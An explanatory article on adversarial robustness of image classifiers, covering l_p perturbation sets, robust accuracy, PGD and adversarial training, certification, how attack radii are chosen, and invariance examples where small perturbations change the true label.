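# Choosing the set of input changes a classifier should withstand, and the limits of a union of l_p balls

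## What a perturbation set is and how robustness is measured against it

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Classifiers built from neural networks can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs that somebody has altered on purpose, which are called adversarial examples. In the typical case for images, according to the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), people cannot see the change and still recognize the original class, but the classifier switches to another. Researchers have also carried out physical attacks, misleading face recognition with printed eyeglass frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

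No classifier should keep its answer under every change to its input, because enough change turns a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. A claim of robustness therefore needs a perturbation set, the set of changes under which the classifier's answer must stay the same. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, describe it informally as the set of examples that count as equivalent to the original.

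### Measuring the size of a change

Most research defines the set by size. To a computer an image is a list of numbers, here grey values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a change is a second list that the attacker adds to the first. Four measures of the length of that second list are in common use:

- l_0 counts the entries that are not zero.
- l_1 adds up the absolute values of the entries.
- l_2 is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
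- l_infinity is the largest absolute value among the entries.

The rows below measure three changes to a four-pixel image, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8). The first change brightens the first pixel by 0.2 and darkens the second by 0.1. The other two are a faint change to every pixel and a strong change to one.

| Change | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
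| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0.3, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An l_p ball of radius epsilon is the set of all changes whose l_p norm is at most epsilon. Of the three changes, the l_infinity ball of radius 0.1 contains only the faint one, and the l_1 ball of radius 0.3 contains only the other two, so neither ball contains the other. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gives the general condition for an input with d entries, which is that the l_1 radius lies strictly between the l_infinity radius and d times that radius (here, between 0.1 and 0.4).

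The contrast is much larger in real images. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries. Shifting every entry by 0.03 is a faint change, but its l_1 norm is about 92. An l_1 ball of radius 12 excludes this change, yet it would let an attacker change 12 entries from 0 to 1.

### Robust error and robust accuracy

Once the perturbation set S is fixed, robust error has an exact definition. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, write it for any set S, including sets of rotations, where "adding" the change means applying it:

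$$R(f;S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

Here f is the classifier, x is an input and y is its true label. The bracket equals 1 if at least one change in S makes f misclassify x, and 0 otherwise. The expectation averages this over inputs, so R is the share of inputs on which an attacker limited to changes in S can succeed. Robust accuracy is 1 minus R.

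If S contains only the change that does nothing, R is the ordinary error rate. Adding changes to S can raise R but never lower it, so a robust accuracy of 60% means little unless we know S. R also counts a prediction that is stable but wrong as an error. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defines local robustness as the prediction staying constant throughout a ball. A classifier that labels every input "cat" meets that condition everywhere, but its robust accuracy is only the share of inputs that are cats.

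A small classifier shows how robustness depends on S. Suppose it computes the score 3x₄ − 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.8 from the four pixels and outputs "A" when the score is positive and "B" otherwise. The image above scores 0.7, and its true label is A. Within the l_infinity ball of radius 0.1, an attacker can lower the score most by brightening the first two pixels by 0.1 and darkening the fourth by 0.1. The score falls to 0.1, so the output is still A. Within the l_1 ball of radius 0.3, the attacker can darken the fourth pixel, which has the largest weight, by the full 0.3. The score falls to −0.2 and the output becomes B, so on this image the classifier is robust against the l_infinity ball but not against the l_1 ball.

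### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

For a score this simple, we can compute the worst change directly from the weights. For a deep network, deciding whether a ball contains a damaging change is NP-complete, so in practice exact methods become too slow as networks grow, and both attackers and defenders use search instead.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defense into one formula:

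$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights and L is the loss, a smooth measure of how wrong the answer is. The loss replaces the yes-or-no error because a search needs slopes to follow. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change in S that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights that keep even this worst-case loss small. Adversarial training alternates between the two, attacking each training input and then adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the attacked version.

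The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. For an l_infinity ball one step is

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

where α is the step size. Return to the four-pixel image, with epsilon = 0.1 and α = 0.04, and suppose that two steps have already produced the change (0.08, 0.08, 0, −0.08). The loss rises as the score falls, so its gradient points along (2, 1, 0, −3). The attack keeps only the signs, (1, 1, 0, −1), multiplies them by 0.04 and adds them, which gives (0.12, 0.12, 0, −0.12). This lies outside the ball. The projection moves it to the nearest point inside by cutting each entry back to the allowed range, and the result is (0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.1), the worst change found above.

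PGD under the l_∞ norm uses the sign of the gradient because, to a first approximation, that step raises the loss fastest among all steps whose largest entry is at most α. Under l_1, the fastest step changes only the pixel with the steepest slope. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, derive both steps from the same rule. They also point out a gap in the theory of adversarial training. Danskin's theorem lets the trainer compute the gradient at the worst change and ignore the maximization, but only if the attack has found the worst change. PGD isn't guaranteed to find it on a deep network, and the case for the method is that it has worked in practice.

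How close PGD comes to the true maximum loss has to be tested empirically. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Two years later Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on handwritten digits against gradient-based attacks in several norms, and found that part of the apparent robustness vanished under attacks that use no gradients. This is called gradient masking, because the damaging changes still existed but the gradients no longer pointed toward them.

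### What an attack shows and what a certificate shows

A successful attack shows that the classifier is not robust on that input, because it finds a change in S that produces a wrong answer. Testing by attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better search might succeed where an attack failed. A certificate is a proof that no change in S alters the classifier's answer on a given input, so the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified gives a lower bound. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes both bounds on what it calls true robust accuracy.

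Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, an attack breaks 35 of those, and a certifier proves 40 safe. Robust accuracy on these images is then between 40% and 55%. The remaining 15 correctly labeled images are undecided, and a stronger attack could break some of them or a tighter proof could show that some are safe.

Interval bound propagation, a common way to build a certificate, passes a range of values for each pixel through the network instead of a single image. In the four-pixel example, the first pixel can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the fourth from 0.7 to 0.9, and so on. The score must then lie between 0.1 and 1.3, so it is always positive and the answer is always A. This range is exact for one weighted sum, but in a deep network the method computes a new range at every layer and ignores how the values depend on one another, so the ranges widen to include outputs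 that no allowed input could produce. Any certificate it produces is still valid, but it often fails to certify inputs that are in fact safe.

Some certifiers always return a definite result, but their running time can grow exponentially. Randomized smoothing avoids this growth by taking the classifier's most common prediction over many noisy copies of the input. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and Mangal and colleagues noted in 2023 that the sampling takes so much computation that researchers typically tested it on 1% of the validation images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

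Adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimizes an upper bound (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). Adversarial training usually produces more accurate networks, but their robustness is hard to prove. Certified training makes the proof easier but often lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. The best recent methods combine the two objectives.

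Most robust accuracies in the literature are measured with attacks, so they are upper limits on the true robust accuracy. For example, the public leaderboard RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks. It reports the result as the "best known" robust accuracy, and its maintainers invite anyone with a stronger attack to lower it.

### Two demands on the set

Both limits take S as given, and even a perfect certificate cannot show that S is the right set. The choice of S must be based on something outside the mathematics, namely the true label, which is the class that competent human judges would assign to the input, perturbed or not. S should contain the changes that an attacker can make and that preserve the true label, and it should contain no change that alters it.

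Wong and Kolter give the first demand a testable form. For a recorded pair of an original input and a real perturbed version of it, the set around the original should contain a point very close to the perturbed version. When a set fails this test, a classifier can score well against it and still be fooled by the changes attackers actually make. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing webpage detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimization.

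The second demand is that every change inside the ball leave the correct label as it was. This is easier to overlook, because the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) makes the assumption explicit. Where it is false, robust accuracy counts some mistakes as correct answers. For example, if a change inside the ball turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier that still answers "3" is counted as robust. The changed image is then called an invariance example.

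A set can fail both demands at once, as a drawing adapted from one by Tramèr and colleagues shows. A dot marks the input, and everything beyond a vertical line one centimeter to its right belongs to another class. To the left, the dot's own class extends for ten centimeters, all of which an attacker can reach. A circle of radius two centimeters around the dot crosses the line on the right and includes points whose true label differs. On the left, it leaves out eight centimeters of changes that the classifier should withstand. A radius of less than one centimeter would fix the first fault but leave out more changes on the left. A larger radius would include more of those changes but also more points from the other class. No radius meets both demands, because a circle extends equally far in every direction and the dot's class does not.

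Critics have long made the related complaint that l_p balls are too weak a model of an attacker, because real attackers do not confine themselves to a ball, and also too strong, because few attackers control every pixel. Mangal and colleagues accept much of this but defend the balls as a minimal requirement for safety-critical uses. That defense is reasonable for the first demand, provided that the ball is small enough to respect the second.

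### The union of balls and union accuracy

A single ball can cover more changes only if it grows in every direction its norm allows. The usual alternative is to use several small balls and require robustness against all of them. Maini and colleagues define the union as the set of all changes that lie in at least one of the balls, each with its own radius. The four-pixel classifier withstood the l_infinity ball but failed against the l_1 ball, so it fails against their union.

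Union accuracy is robust accuracy with the union as the perturbation set, so an input counts only if the classifier labels it correctly under every perturbation in every ball. As *S2O* (2026) notes, it can never exceed the lowest accuracy for a single norm. How far it falls below that depends on how much the failures overlap. If 60 of 100 images survive l_infinity attacks and 50 survive l_1 attacks, union accuracy is 50% when every image that fails the first test also fails the second, and 10% when the failures overlap as little as possible. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) works out the extreme cases, including one where each input is misclassified under exactly one of two attacks and union accuracy is zero.

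The average over the two norms, 55% in this example, is higher than the maximum possible union accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh use such averages to study the conflict between norms, but they prefer the union for security because a real attacker picks whichever perturbation works on the given input. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union robustness" to mean the average of accuracies under l_infinity and l_2 attacks, so comparing its figure with strict union accuracy would make the model look more robust than it is.

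*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that their worst-case accuracy over several norms averaged 23.5 percentage points below their l_infinity accuracy, while their average accuracy over the norms was only 12.3 points below it. Models trained against l_infinity changes were consistently weakest against l_1 changes. Models trained for several norms at once also have low union accuracy. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports 18.23% for a method designed for this purpose on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, up from 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. These accuracies were measured using attacks, so the true accuracies may be lower.

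## How the radius of a ball is chosen

Robust accuracy depends on the radius of the ball as much as on its norm. Researchers usually copy the radius from earlier papers, because results are comparable only if the attacks were limited to the same ball. Most of this research uses three image datasets: MNIST (grey handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. The usual radii are as follows.

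| Dataset | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (0.016) | 3 | 40 |

For l_p attacks on ImageNet, RobustBench ranks models only at the l_infinity radius of 4/255. The other two ImageNet values are the reference radii from *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026).

Some radii are written as fractions of 255 because each color channel of a pixel is stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. A radius of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every channel by up to eight steps. Mądry and colleagues trained their 2017 networks at 0.3 on MNIST and at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and those networks became standard targets for new attacks. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fixed 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They relied on thresholds from the literature, which they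 wrote were chosen "such that the true label should stay the same". Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) wrote in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that, as far as they knew, nobody had given reasons for the usual thresholds.

### Invisible changes and trainable models

Someone could defend a radius by arguing that people can't see changes of that size, that images of different classes lie much farther apart than the radius, or that training still works at that size.

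Invisibility can plausibly justify an l_inf radius of 8/255 on photographs, but not 0.3 on MNIST, where the attacker can turn the whole black background a visible grey. It is also a poor criterion for l_1 and l_2 balls. On CIFAR-10, an l_1 radius of 12 allows a change of about one step out of 255 in each of the 3,072 entries, which nobody would notice, but it also allows the attacker to turn four black pixels white. On MNIST, the l_2 radius of 2 also allows four such pixels, and the l_1 radius of 10 allows ten. Requiring invisibility is also stricter than necessary, since people still recognize a stop sign with a sticker on it.

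Trainability matters because a benchmark can distinguish training methods only at a radius where some succeed and others fail. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested MNIST at the smaller radius of 0.1. After ordinary training, the larger of its two networks still classified 86% of attacked digits correctly, against 98.7% for the best robust method, which leaves little room for comparison. On CIFAR-10 at 0.031, ordinary training scored 0% and the best robust method 49%. These results make 0.031 a useful radius for comparing methods, but they are not evidence about true labels, which do not depend on what anyone can train.

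### The class-separation argument

Yang and colleagues made the second ground precise by calling a dataset r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each training image, and then for each test image, they searched exhaustively for the nearest training image of another class and measured the l_infinity distance to it.

| Dataset | Radius they tested | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the smallest distance |
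|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some of its classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images, which were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Two of the tested radii are much smaller than the usual ones. The usual radii are still less than half the distance, but only slightly on MNIST, where the radius is 0.3 and half the distance is 0.369.

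Half the distance matters because of a theorem. If a data distribution is r-separated, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy at radius r, and the proof constructs it:

$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\ \mathrm{dist}\big(x,X^{(i)}\big)$$

Here X⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all images of class i that the distribution can produce, so g outputs the nearest class. Suppose the classes are at least 0.2 apart and an attacker moves a picture of a cat by less than 0.1. The altered picture is less than 0.1 from the cat class and more than 0.1 from every other class, because the original was at least 0.2 from each of them. Therefore g still outputs "cat".

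Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, and some researchers had concluded that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Yang and colleagues point out that the theoretical example behind this conclusion requires an attacker who can move an input by the full distance between the averages of the two classes. On real images, the usual radii are far smaller than the distance between classes, so they attribute the loss to training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training left a gap of 50 percentage points between robust accuracy on training and test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the best robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%.

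### Where the argument falls short

The measurements are in l_infinity, and on MNIST the argument fails for the other two norms. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest distance between classes among 10,000 digits as 3.03 in l_2 and 19.16 in l_1. Half of these distances, 1.52 and 9.58, are smaller than the usual radii of 2 and 10. In each norm, the image midway between the closest pair therefore lies inside the balls around both digits, and any label a classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. This makes 100% robust accuracy impossible, though the loss may be small because few pairs may be that close. On CIFAR-10 the usual radii are well below half the smallest distance, which is 1.8 in l_2 and 65 in l_1.

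Risse and colleagues compare the radius of a ball with the full distance between the centers of two balls. They estimate that every classifier on CIFAR-10 must trade accuracy for robustness at a radius of about 0.25 in l_infinity. But two balls of equal radius meet when the radius is half the distance between their centers, so with their measured distance of 0.27, the conflict begins at about 0.135.

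A sample also overstates the separation, because adding images can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it. With 10,000 images, Risse and colleagues found smallest l_infinity distances of 0.88 on MNIST and 0.27 on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found 0.737 and 0.212 on the larger training sets. They concede that their theorem is about whole distributions and that they measured only samples, but argue that close pairs must be rare if none appears in the test sets. This argument is reasonable if the question is accuracy on those test sets.

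The separation argument does not establish the true labels of the unsampled images between the classes. Two images of different classes usually differ in many ways unrelated to the class, so the distance between them can be much larger than the change needed to alter a label. Suppose a grey image has 100 pixels. Four of them form a white stroke that decides the label, and each of the other 96 differs by about 0.2 from one image to the next. An image with the stroke and an image without it then differ by 4 in the stroke and by about 19 in the rest, so their l_1 distance is about 23. The separation argument would allow a radius of 10, since that is less than half the distance, 11.5. But an attacker can change the true label by erasing only the stroke, which is an l_1 change of 4. The nearest-class classifier keeps its old answer because the erased image is 4 away from the original and about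 19 away from the other class, so this is an invariance example. Only human judges who label the altered images can show where this starts to happen in real data.

A robust classifier can also exist but be hard to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a theorem about a family of data distributions in which the last entry of every input reveals the label. A learner can use that entry to reach 100% accuracy on unperturbed data. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy also exists for each distribution, but it must infer the label from the other entries, and the rule connecting them to the label can be any yes-or-no function. Twenty two-valued entries have about a million combinations, and a learner cannot infer the label of one combination from the labels of others. So even when the classes are well separated, robust accuracy may stay low with any training method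 unless there is far more data.

### What a single radius hides

Suppose a radius does respect the true labels. A score at that radius is still only one point on a curve. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier misclassify x, or 0 if it already does. The robustness curve gives robust accuracy as a function of epsilon:

$$A(\epsilon)=\Pr\big[d(x)>\epsilon\big]$$

The curve starts at the ordinary accuracy and never rises. The curves of two classifiers can cross, as in this example with F and G and ten images that both label correctly. The entries are values of d(x) in steps of 1/255.

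| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 |

At a radius of 4/255, robust accuracy on the ten images is 90% for F and 50% for G. Both score 50% at 6/255, and at 8/255 G leads by 50% to 30%. The ranking changes because F has a moderate margin on almost every image, while G has a large margin on half of them and hardly any on the rest.

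Risse and colleagues proved that such reversals can occur any number of times as the radius grows. For any two finite lists of radii with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that the first classifier has higher robust accuracy than the second at every radius on one list and lower robust accuracy at every radius on the other. They also found reversals in published CIFAR-10 models. The table gives these models' robust accuracies under l_infinity attacks, converted from the reported robust errors.

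| Radius | Adversarial training | Training on a provable bound | Margin training plus adversarial training | Margin training for l_1 and l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training was the best of the four methods at a radius of 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. The networks were small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and their accuracies are far below today's. The margin-plus-adversarial model was trained for a radius of only 2/255, so its score at 8/255 is weak evidence of how the method would do if trained for that radius. Even so, all three radii were within the range commonly used in papers, and an author could have picked the one that suited a favored method. Of 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results at a single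 radius.

A fixed radius can also distort training. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, Risse and colleagues saw the curves change slope at about 0.1, the radius used in training. They read this as a possible sign of overfitting, in which training pushes the decision boundary only just past the edge of the ball. Such a model scores well at 0.1 but may fail at slightly larger radii.

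### Measuring the smallest successful change

An attack at a fixed radius shows only whether it found a wrong answer inside the ball. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes any wrong answer, so one run per image yields the whole curve of robust accuracy against radius. One of the attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* adapts projected gradient descent for this. It starts with a ball whose radius is the estimated distance to the decision boundary. Whenever it succeeds, it shrinks the ball toward the smallest successful change so far, and otherwise it expands it. Like any attack, it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, in this case at every radius.

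No single attack is best on every image, so Scionis and colleagues run several on each image and keep the smallest successful change. To limit the number of passes through the network, they start with no attacks and repeatedly add whichever extra computation brings the largest improvement per pass. They built these ensembles on 17 defenses and checked them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each.

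With 12,000 passes per image and at the usual radii, the ensemble matched or lowered AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy for 29 of the 30 defenses in l_2, 20 in l_1 and 13 in l_infinity. The largest reduction was in l_2, where the estimate for one ImageNet model fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. In l_infinity, AutoAttack remained stronger by an average of 0.2 percentage points on the 13 defenses held back for checking. Unlike AutoAttack, which includes one attack that does not use gradients, the ensemble relies entirely on gradients, so gradient masking could still make a defense look more robust than it is.

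The defenses' rankings changed a good deal with the radius. On CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defenses shifted by at least five places as the l_2 radius varied, and on ImageNet all ten shifted by at least two places in l_infinity. Some of these shifts probably mean little, because at very large radii every defense's accuracy is close to zero and a few images can decide the order. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of defenses whose l_infinity curves crossed beyond the usual radius. The l_infinity order at the usual radius is therefore a better guide to the order at larger radii than the number of shifts suggests.

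Scionis and colleagues propose to rank defenses by the area under the curve, divided by the area for an imaginary defense that equals the best tested one on each image. For images that a classifier labels correctly, this area is the average of d(x). In the example above it is 6.9 for F, 7.4 for G and 9.0 for the imaginary defense, so F scores 0.77 and G scores 0.82. G ranks first even though it fails on half the images at 3/255. F is still the better choice for anyone who expects attacks of at most 4/255, and Scionis and colleagues advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the use at hand.

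### The best accuracies at the usual radii

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish model tables with RobustBench, but these cover only some combinations of dataset and norm. The right-hand column below gives higher results from other sources or, where RobustBench has no ranking, the best result among the 30 defenses above.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best in RobustBench | Best elsewhere |
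|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l_infinity, 8/255 | 73.71% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | l_2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | l_1, 12 | no ranking | 51.7% |
| ImageNet | l_infinity, 4/255 | 59.68% | none higher found |
| ImageNet | l_2, 3 | no ranking | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | l_1, 40 | no ranking | 40.7% |

The 73.71% is from a 2024 network that still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Wu, Song and colleagues reported the two higher CIFAR-10 figures in 2025, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on real photographs and synthetic ones from an image generator. At 8/255, their smaller model reached 71.31%, and a larger model trained for five times as many rounds reached 74.97%. In early 2021, the best figure in RobustBench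 was 66.56%.

The l_1 and ImageNet l_2 figures rest on 1,000 images each, so chance could move them by a percentage point or two. Models outside the 30 may also do better. The 51.7% comes from a network that was trained against l_1 attacks and has only 35.7% accuracy at 8/255 in l_infinity. In the same tests, the CIFAR-10 network with the highest l_infinity accuracy, 67.9%, had 9.5% accuracy in l_1.

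## When the ball is too large: perturbations that change the true label

The accuracies in the last table compare each answer on a perturbed image with the label of the original, so they count invariance examples as correct answers. Whether a ball can contain any depends on how far an image can move before people would label it differently. For an image x with true label y, Tramèr and colleagues write this distance as

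$$\epsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\|:\ O(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

Here O(x+δ) is the true label of the perturbed image, and ⊥ stands for images that people cannot assign to any class. So ε\*(x) is the size of the smallest change that turns x into a recognizable member of another class. Smearing a digit until nobody can read it does not count. The value depends on the norm and the image. In the earlier example of a 100-pixel image whose label depends on a white stroke, erasing the stroke was an l_1 change of 4, so ε\*(x) is at most 4 in the l_1 norm.

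### Sensitivity examples and invariance examples

The usual adversarial example is a sensitivity example, which changes the classifier's prediction but not the true label, whereas an invariance example changes the true label but not the prediction.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues introduced invariance examples with no limit on the size of the change. They built an image classifier that can run backward, from its internal values to an image. They combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining internal values of a second and computed the image that produces both. It looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as it gave the first. Tramèr and colleagues added a size limit because the attack is trivial without one. To attack a picture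 of an 8, someone could submit a picture of any other digit that the classifier already mistakes for an 8.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows that a single flaw can cause both kinds of error. Its example is a classifier that must tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on, but ignores ten of the coordinates when it measures the distance from the center. An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can move length from the other coordinates into those ten, so that the point stays on the outer sphere but the classifier places it on the inner one. An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can add length in the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier's answer does not change. Each attack works from only one sphere, so a test for sensitivity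 examples alone would find nothing wrong with the classifier on the inner sphere.

### Why no radius works when distance and label disagree

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if, starting from any input, every input of the same class is nearer than every input of another class. The l_p norms are not aligned. Jacobsen and colleagues made a nearly invisible change, with an l_2 norm of 24.3, to an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball. A smaller change, with a norm of 23.2, removed the ball and left a strawberry as the object in the picture.

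Around an image x where distance and label disagree, no radius meets both demands, as with the circle and the vertical line earlier. A radius smaller than ε\*(x) leaves out some changes that preserve the label. Any of these may produce a sensitivity example, though training sometimes also protects against changes outside the ball. A radius of ε\*(x) or larger includes an image of another class. A classifier that is robust on the whole ball must give that image the label of x, which makes it an invariance example.

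Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance, which would solve the problem, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance for handwritten digits, we could classify every new image correctly by storing one labeled image of each digit and giving the new image the label of the nearest one. If the new image shows a 3, alignment guarantees that the stored 3 is nearer than the other nine stored images. This classifier needs only ten stored images, whereas the nearest-class classifier in the class-separation argument needed every image that the distribution can produce. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can define an aligned distance as 0 between two images with the same label and 1 between any others.

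The lemma applies to a distance that ranks every pair of images correctly. A defender needs only a set of changes that preserve the label and cover what a particular attacker can do. The proof gives no reason to think that such a set is equally hard to build.

### Changing the class of a digit inside the usual ball

The argument leaves open whether the radii in use exceed ε\*(x) for many images. To find out, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits and asked people what they saw. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models had become strongly robust at sizeable radii.

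The automated method starts from a test digit and collects training images of other digits. It rotates these by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to six pixels, and also slants and resizes them, none of which should change the digit they show. For l_0, it picks the result that differs from the test digit in the fewest pixels. It then groups the differing pixels into clusters and tries every combination of clusters, since often only one of them matters. For instance, erasing part of the left side of an 8 is enough to turn it into a 3. The method uses a generative model to pick the combination that looks most like the new digit, which halves the number of changed pixels. The successful examples changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average.

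For l_infinity, the method picks a similar digit from a chosen class, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and moves every pixel toward the matching pixel in that digit by at most the radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced this limit.

Forty people then labeled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label. For unaltered digits, everyone agreed on the label for 98 of 100 images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

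| Norm and radius | How the researchers made the examples | Share with a new true label |
|---|---|---|
| l_0, no fixed radius | automatically | 55% |
| l_infinity, 0.3 | automatically | 21% |
| l_infinity, 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| l_infinity, 0.4 | automatically | 37% |
| l_infinity, 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

The 55% and 21% may be too high. The paper reports that 34 of the 100 l_0 images kept their old label and 18 produced no agreement, which with the 55 makes 107. The 2019 version by Jacobsen and colleagues gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. For l_infinity at 0.3, it gives 14 agreed changes. The higher figures probably come from a looser rule, also used in the paper, that takes the most common answer as the label.

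Even 14% is a lot for a ball that researchers chose so that labels would stay the same. It is also likely an underestimate, since a more skillful search could change the class of more digits. The jump from 37% to 88% at a radius of 0.4 shows how much the automated method missed.

Tramèr and colleagues next ran several classifiers on the altered digits whose true label had changed. The table shows how often each classifier predicted the new label.

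| Classifier | l_0 examples | l_infinity, 0.3 | l_infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, l_infinity at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, l_2 at 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, which first makes each pixel black or white | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Against ordinary attacks at 0.4, Binary-ABS had a robust accuracy of 60%. The samples are small. At 0.3 there were only 21 successful examples, so the 33% represents seven images. The comparison also depends on the undefended network, which in the 2019 version gave the same label as people on only 54% of the l_0 examples, slightly less than the adversarially trained network's 56%.

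Two further experiments support the claim that adversarial training makes the problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at l_infinity radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that the networks agreed with people less often as the radius grew. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tested their own small network on the handmade digits. It agreed with people on 80% of them after ordinary training and on 57.9% after adversarial training at radius 0.3.

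Training at a small radius does not fully avoid the damage. Networks trained at radii below 0.1 still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. Robustness also hardly extends beyond the training radius. A network trained at 0.2 had 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it kept the old labels on altered digits at 0.3 and 0.4 more often than an undefended network did. Training at a small radius can therefore make a network more prone to invariance errors at larger radii without making it robust there.

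### A valid certificate for wrong answers

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues proved that, on at least 87% of the MNIST test images, no l_infinity change of up to 0.4 could move a particular network away from the correct test label. Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 automated examples at 0.4, including those that had failed to change the true label. The network gave the original label on 96 of them, but its labels matched the human judges' on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade examples, its labels matched the judges' on 12%.

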